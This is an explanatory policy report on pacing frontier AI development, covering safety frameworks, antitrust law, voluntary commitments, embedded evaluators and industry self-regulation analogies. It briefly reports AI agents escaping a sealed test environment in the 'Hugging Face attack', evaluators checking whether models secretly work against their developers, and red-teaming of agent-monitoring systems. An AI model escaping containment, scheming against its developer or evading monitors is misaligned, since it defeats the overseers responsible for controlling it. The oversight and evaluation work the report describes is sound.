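Meta would rate Astra twice, before and after safeguards, as it did with Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Meta (2026) could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was "high risk" in both cybersecurity and biology without safeguards, but judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released it. Meta might well have released Astra too if it trusted its filters. If Meta had reached Astra's level after OpenAI did, the 2025 uniqueness test might also have kept Meta's model out of the critical category.

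Under the September 2025 version of its safety policy, Google DeepMind assessed how much a model would add to the harm from human attackers, whereas OpenAI assesses what the model can do almost alone. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe Google's use of safety-case reviews before launch. After such a review, a model like Astra could be approved, restricted or delayed, depending on how convincing the reviewers found its safeguards. xAI counts hacking among the "dual-use capabilities" it assesses.

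### How independent reviewers rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed rating of the policies' texts, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The paper scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost no company put a number on the risk it would accept or specified when it would pause development.

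SaferAI, a French non-profit, used a similar approach in July 2025 and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard draws on methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, which rely on decades of accident data that AI developers lack. But a company doesn't need such data to state in advance when it would stop.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. In December 2025 its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again put Anthropic first overall and in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran more kinds of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic had dropped its pledge by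 then, but it kept its lead partly because companies also earn credit for transparency, research and governance. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how firmly Anthropic's safety policy binds it.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, after introducing its new framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. The actual changes may be smaller than the ranks suggest, since less than a tenth of a grade point separated xAI from Meta in December.

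## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Developers would have less use for competitor clauses if they all agreed to the same safeguards and the same pace. In the United States, such an agreement may be illegal. Competition (antitrust) law is based on the belief that customers do better when rivals decide separately what to make and when to sell it. A joint slowdown would leave customers with weaker models for longer, which is a harm under that law even if every company is sincere about its reasons for slowing down.

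Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all bring cases, and customers can collect three times their losses.

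### A training limit, a shared test and an incident report

An agreed limit on training carries the most legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks like a restriction of output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se. He applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A contract among the developers is much riskier. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still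 hold back another company's product.

Courts might not treat a pause as automatically illegal, because they reserve that treatment for agreements whose effects they know well. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. The Court still found the limit illegal, so a developer whose pause is judged under the rule of reason could still lose.

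A shared safety test would probably come under the rule of reason, because it need not reduce what anyone sells. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that treatment for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to actual losses. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a promise to withhold any model that failed the test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables from companies that promise to slow down together.

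Exchanging incident reports is the safest of these arrangements. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an exemption for such exchanges, but the act's original term ended in 2025 and the exemption now depends on Congress extending it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that the comparison with cyber threats holds for model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques, but not for release dates or the pace of development. A report on how agents escaped a sealed test environment would fit the first group. If it also described the next model's abilities and launch date, it would give rivals commercially useful information.

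Combining data from several companies would not necessarily solve this. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes an information-exchange case in which the Justice Department rejected the idea that plaintiffs must show that competitors swapped individual figures. The circumstances as a whole can be enough.

### When competition itself is the danger

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that rivals could restrict competition for the sake of safety. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. AI developers defending a joint slowdown would most obviously make a similar argument, that a slower race is safer.

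The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Under the rule of reason, a judge may ask how an agreement affects competition but not whether competition is good for the public. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said that an industry that believes competition is too dangerous should take the argument to Congress.

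This is awkward for the developers because they usually justify pacing by arguing that competitive pressure makes companies cut corners, and the better they prove this, the more their defence resembles the engineers'. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who are not customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so only the scale of the harm clearly separates the two cases.

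Developers can defend a shared test more easily than a limit on training. They can argue that a test benefits competition by helping buyers compare products and trust them. A limit on training keeps the better product from buyers altogether. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, objects to any weighing of safety against lost competition. The contributor says that the 1978 decision arguably forbids it, that the agencies lack the expertise, and that other social goals would soon be used to excuse other restraints.

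Industries have also misused this kind of cooperation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls while they worked on the technology together. The carmakers settled without a trial.

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. An agreement to keep models less capable than developers could make them would be similar in form, although the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected the public.

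European law allows some agreements that restrict competition. The companies must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A joint test could plausibly meet these conditions. A training limit would meet them less easily, since its purpose is to slow one kind of technical progress.

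### The lawful routes

| Route | Who must act | What it could cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral conduct | One company | Its own pauses, thresholds and evaluators | Rivals owe it nothing in return |
| Standard-setting body | Developers, preferably with outside experts and users | Common tests, definitions and reporting formats | Agreed limits on pace stay risky |
| Business review letter | Companies apply and the Justice Department answers | The particular plan they describe | States and customers can still sue |
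| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president or a delegate sponsors the agreement, and the attorney general must clear it | Possibly even limits on pace, if they serve national defence | It needs a willing administration |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever the statute allows | It has no force abroad |

A company may lawfully watch its rivals and respond to them. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful" for firms to tacitly follow one another's prices, and the same reasoning should apply to pauses. Companies can admit embedded evaluators on the same basis, since each can do so on its own.

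Public offers to competitors carry more legal risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled, although the FTC did not claim that the rival had accepted. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's offer had a public purpose that Valassis's lacked, but it also depended on what competitors did.

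A standards body can write tests that all developers use, as long as its members don't use the tests against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a respected safety organisation liable because volunteers from a competing firm had used its boiler code to make a newcomer's product look unsafe. The leading AI developers would face the same temptation if they ran a standards body. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, the three companies were reportedly working on such a body in September, and Altman told staff that it could not rely on the US government to lead.

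In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the 2020 pandemic, the agencies aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. General guidance would also help, but both withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Mercatus Center submitted a comment asking the agencies to presume that joint AI ventures benefit competition if they are reasonably limited to work such as research, testing and validation.

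Section 708 offers much stronger protection. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then work out a voluntary agreement with the companies, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. No one has tested whether slowing AI development counts as helping national defence, and an agreement would require Trump to sponsor a slowdown he rejects.

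Congress could also amend the joint-research statute. Felstead would permit output limits tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered AI ability, through a transparent, temporary process that is open to review.

### The request for a waiver

In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei suggested that some coordination could go ahead "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by October approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than permission for certain conversations.

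Sacks replied that the companies should expect no waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together set off "all of my alarm bells", because the companies would get barriers to entry as well as permission to cooperate. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. The department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance, and he offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that, as of 17 September, none had asked for a meeting.

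Neither official could have granted a full waiver. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away the right of customers and states to sue. The president's involvement doesn't remove that right either. The White House accord promises regular meetings, but in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

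On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they cite his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking the government for rules. American law generally protects joint lobbying.

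An obvious weakness of the complaint is that the executives, while agreeing that progress should be slower, set no common date, limit or penalty in their public statements. Anthropic also released a new model four days after the filing. Even a weak case can deter companies, though. If, for illustration, a court found that a slowdown had cost Anthropic's customers 10% of a year's payments, the loss would be $6.5 billion at last summer's annual rate of $65 billion, and the trebled damages would be $19.5 billion. Customers would have to prove their loss. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to separate xAI from what appears to be the same case, but that decision does not establish that the companies agreed to anything.

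### Whether antitrust is the real obstacle

Companies already share a good deal of safety information under present law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers, for example, weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards, but it doesn't commit any member to slowing development.

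OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already public. Felstead suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain the restriction. Commercial secrecy would explain it equally well, since neither company would want a rival to examine its next product. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the same exercise as a sign that legal uncertainty discourages deeper cooperation, but the Center relies on Felstead's article, so it adds no independent evidence.

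The companies seem able to cooperate when they want to. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cites April reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models, which threatens their profits. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the three had been cooperating on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, says that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

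Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. None of this shows that a joint limit on training would be lawful. Kanter and Lehane were talking about safety work in general, and Felstead's warning about a binding pause still applies. The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of agreement, so they disagree less than they seem to.

Antitrust law matters most where companies need enforcement as well as trust. Embedded evaluators and public reports can build trust, and the law allows both. A contract could penalize a company for continuing development, but courts won't enforce an illegal contract. Felstead notes that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove an illegal agreement in court.

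An exemption would allow such a contract but would not require anyone to sign it. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to antitrust. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's view that regulation is the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. Regulation would also largely remove the antitrust problem, since a company that stops training because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone.

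## How well voluntary promises have held

Until Congress passes a law, any slowdown in the United States depends on companies making and keeping promises. AI developers have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and chemical, nuclear and financial companies have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. The record on the AI promises is mixed, and it is hard to judge because nobody arranged to check most of them.

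### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises that companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models with outsiders, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.

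The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what it promised. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

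These scores measure disclosure, so actual compliance may have been higher. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, since the details could help thieves. A company could also earn a point for something it would have done anyway, so the study can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism.

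The promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, at least in part. The companies said they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's list from that month includes eight of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, and took six months to finish it instead of the three it had allowed itself. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies, but Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic had joined the pledge only after the Seoul summit, which leaves about ten of the original sixteen.

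The companies also promised in Seoul to be open about their models' abilities and risks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. In their most demanding promise, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic removed its own pledge to pause in February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that promise, but the Seoul text contains no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for withdrawing.

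Outsiders also had no figures with which to check OpenAI's best-known promise about safety research. In 2023 the company pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, later said that OpenAI had not kept the pledge, while Altman reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The record is thin, but companies seem more reliable when they promise to publish a document than when they promise to spend money or hold something back.

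### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are supposed to check whether developers keep their promises. In September 2026 Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Altman promised them "employee-like access".

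Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often got limited access, limited information and little time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, faced such limits when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They at first had two days at OpenAI, and eventually six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions from the report. But they said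 that a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited it.

After the September promises, the companies and evaluators argued about publication. In a letter, more than 200 researchers asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people cited by The Indian Express. Both companies partly disputed this. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

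The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and that fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

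METR is the only evaluator on these terms so far. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
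- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The terms for Apollo are the best documented, so they allow the closest comparison with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
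|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Code, data, training records and models relevant to agreed claims; no access to Slack, where staff message one another |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages open discussion | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
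| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence for them |

Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise to one evaluator. The main exception is model architecture, which an employee might see and which could matter when assessing how quickly models are improving.

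OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman said. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So an employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a problem would usually have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

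The other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it and OpenAI plan a longer study in early 2027. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for judging whether promises hold.

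OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers whom it recently fired see a retreat, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". The published terms support their main point about access, though as former employees they may have a grievance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, but it comes from an organisation that has sued OpenAI.

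Even so, the new arrangements go far beyond the summer's. The three investigators in the summer had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days if they work full time for four months.

Outside access has also produced useful results. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in the spring attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and that a METR and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR's November review of Anthropic, which began before the embedding programme and is separate from it, reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, "We redacted a lot." He argued that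 details of what was speeding up the work would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning.

Both companies still choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators who worry about being invited back may censor themselves without any pressure from the company, which is close to what METR and Redwood described.

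### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on outside evaluators too, but gives them a much vaguer role. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
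2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it would apply to an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The accord is also better designed than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it provides for checks by someone outside the company.

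But the accord sets no common test. It leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings, according to Business Standard. It names no regulator to receive the auditors' findings and sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. Reports go to the board, and the accord does not require their publication. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and publicly verifiable. The accord instead makes the same general demands of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as of companies that mainly develop AI models.

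Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law at some point.

The meeting of 3 December added dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put internal controls in place. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum internal standards, according to CNA (2026).

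These steps come in a slightly odd order, since an auditor hired in December may have no standards to audit against until the end of January, and the board may review compliance with standards that are only days old. If each company writes its own standards, the auditor can establish only that the company follows them, not that they are good enough.

OpenAI may already be close to meeting the auditor deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its four assessors support its commitments under the accord. If a six-week study of selected tests counts as an external audit, the other signatories should have little trouble complying. The January deadline will be more informative if the companies publish their standards so that outsiders can compare them.

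### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry made similar promises after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984 and damaged the industry's reputation worldwide. Canadian manufacturers created the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. Every member had to accept codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years the programme required no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

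In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used American government records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, including many whose owners had not joined. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally release, and classed a plant as relatively dirty if it released more. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

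Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the improvements to others.

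Companies chose whether to join, so members might have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar result for pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

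The two findings may differ because the harm falls on different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, so managers have reason to use good advice about preventing it. Pollution mostly harms other people. Voluntary AI standards may similarly work better for preventing a model from damaging its developer's own systems than for reducing a risk spread across the whole public.

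### The nuclear operators' institute

The standard example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after part of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down that March. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant might turn the public and the government against all of them.

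About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and discusses weaknesses with the managers. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the reports confidential, but the chief executives learn the grades at a private annual meeting, where those with poor results have to face their peers.

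Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's managers, and its top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that the institute's criticism had more influence because a regulator could close a plant.

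The companies also have a financial stake in one another's safety. The mutual insurer that covers damage to American nuclear plants considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute, now up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

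The typical American plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none in a typical year by 2010, according to figures that James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission. Government regulation became stricter over the same period, so INPO can't take credit for all of the improvement. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed in years of inspections.

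Peer review is easier among companies that have few secrets from one another. For most of the early history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), electricity companies sold power in separate territories, so an inspector from another company was not a commercial threat. AI developers have considered a rule that would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent evaluators from spreading good safety practices between companies, which is one of the main benefits of INPO's visits.

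### FINRA

FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Hassabis and Amodei have cited as a model, governs firms that compete with one another. It examines brokers' accounts and conduct, investigates complaints, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm generally loses its business. A broker who thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to the courts.

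These powers have not eliminated misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of advisers in FINRA's records had a history of misconduct. Around half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm. Researchers could discover this only because advisers' disciplinary records are public, but no comparable record exists for AI developers.

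An examiner can also miss problems that fall outside its assignment. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business over which FINRA said it had no authority. OpenAI's assessors could miss problems in the same way, since each sees only the part of the company that its agreement covers.

FINRA relies heavily on examinations and on punishment afterwards, and it does not approve every trade in advance, so it is not a close match for the approval office that Sacks fears. Its approach suits fraud, where a regulator can return stolen money, better than catastrophe, which cannot be undone. A FINRA for AI would probably need more power to act before harm occurs, which would make it more open to Sacks's complaint about delay.

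### Which conditions hold for AI

These cases suggest several conditions that help self-governance work, though three industries are too few to establish how much each one matters.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect members' conduct | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: a few evaluators, mostly on the companies' terms |
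| One member's failure costs the others | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Members pay a price for breaking the rules | No | Yes | Yes | No fixed penalty |
| A regulator supports the scheme | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members have little reason to compete on the matter | No | Yes | No | No |
| Experts agree on good practice | Partly | Largely | Largely | No |

FINRA's example suggests that strong competition need not ruin self-governance if the law makes membership compulsory. INPO's members competed less, shared a financial risk, and faced a regulator that could close their plants. AI developers have neither set of conditions. Their current arrangements most resemble Responsible Care, with the important addition of some outside inspection.

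Shared exposure, where one developer's failure hurts the others, is the condition closest to being met. The Hugging Face attack led to demands for rules on every frontier developer, not just OpenAI. The legal costs are less widely shared. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack and what the state's attorney general described as dozens of other incidents, and rivals may even gain customers from such a case. Shared payments like those under the Price-Anderson Act would give each developer a direct financial interest in the others' safety, but companies are unlikely to accept that liability unless the law requires it.

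Insurers do not yet have the role in AI that they have in nuclear power. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. A developer has some reason for caution when an insurer refuses to cover a risk, but that insurer has no reason to inspect developers or charge safer ones lower premiums.

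Penalties are the easiest condition to change without a new institution. Developers could write their promises into contracts with customers, who could then cancel or claim compensation if a company failed to give evaluators access or ignored their findings. Each company could do this without an agreement among rivals. But the promises would protect the public only to the extent that customers enforced them.

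Agreement on good practice will take longer, whoever enforces the rules, because AI evaluators are often examining models that are only months old, while nuclear inspectors could compare plants that had run for years and count their shutdowns. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, said afterwards that the field lacked "good approaches" for understanding and overseeing many agents that work together.

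## Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

None of these arrangements binds a developer in China. Opponents of an American slowdown, Trump among them, argue that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the dangerous models will still be built and the United States will have lost its lead. Amodei accepts much of this. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. If those projects succeeded anyway, he fears China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

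The effect of an American slowdown depends heavily on how long a lead American models have. While they are ahead, a dangerous new ability will probably appear in one of them first. An American delay shorter than the lead therefore postpones the day when anyone has that ability, even if China ignores the delay, so it is too simple to say that the danger would arrive anyway. Any delay beyond that mostly changes who gets it first.

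### How long the lead is

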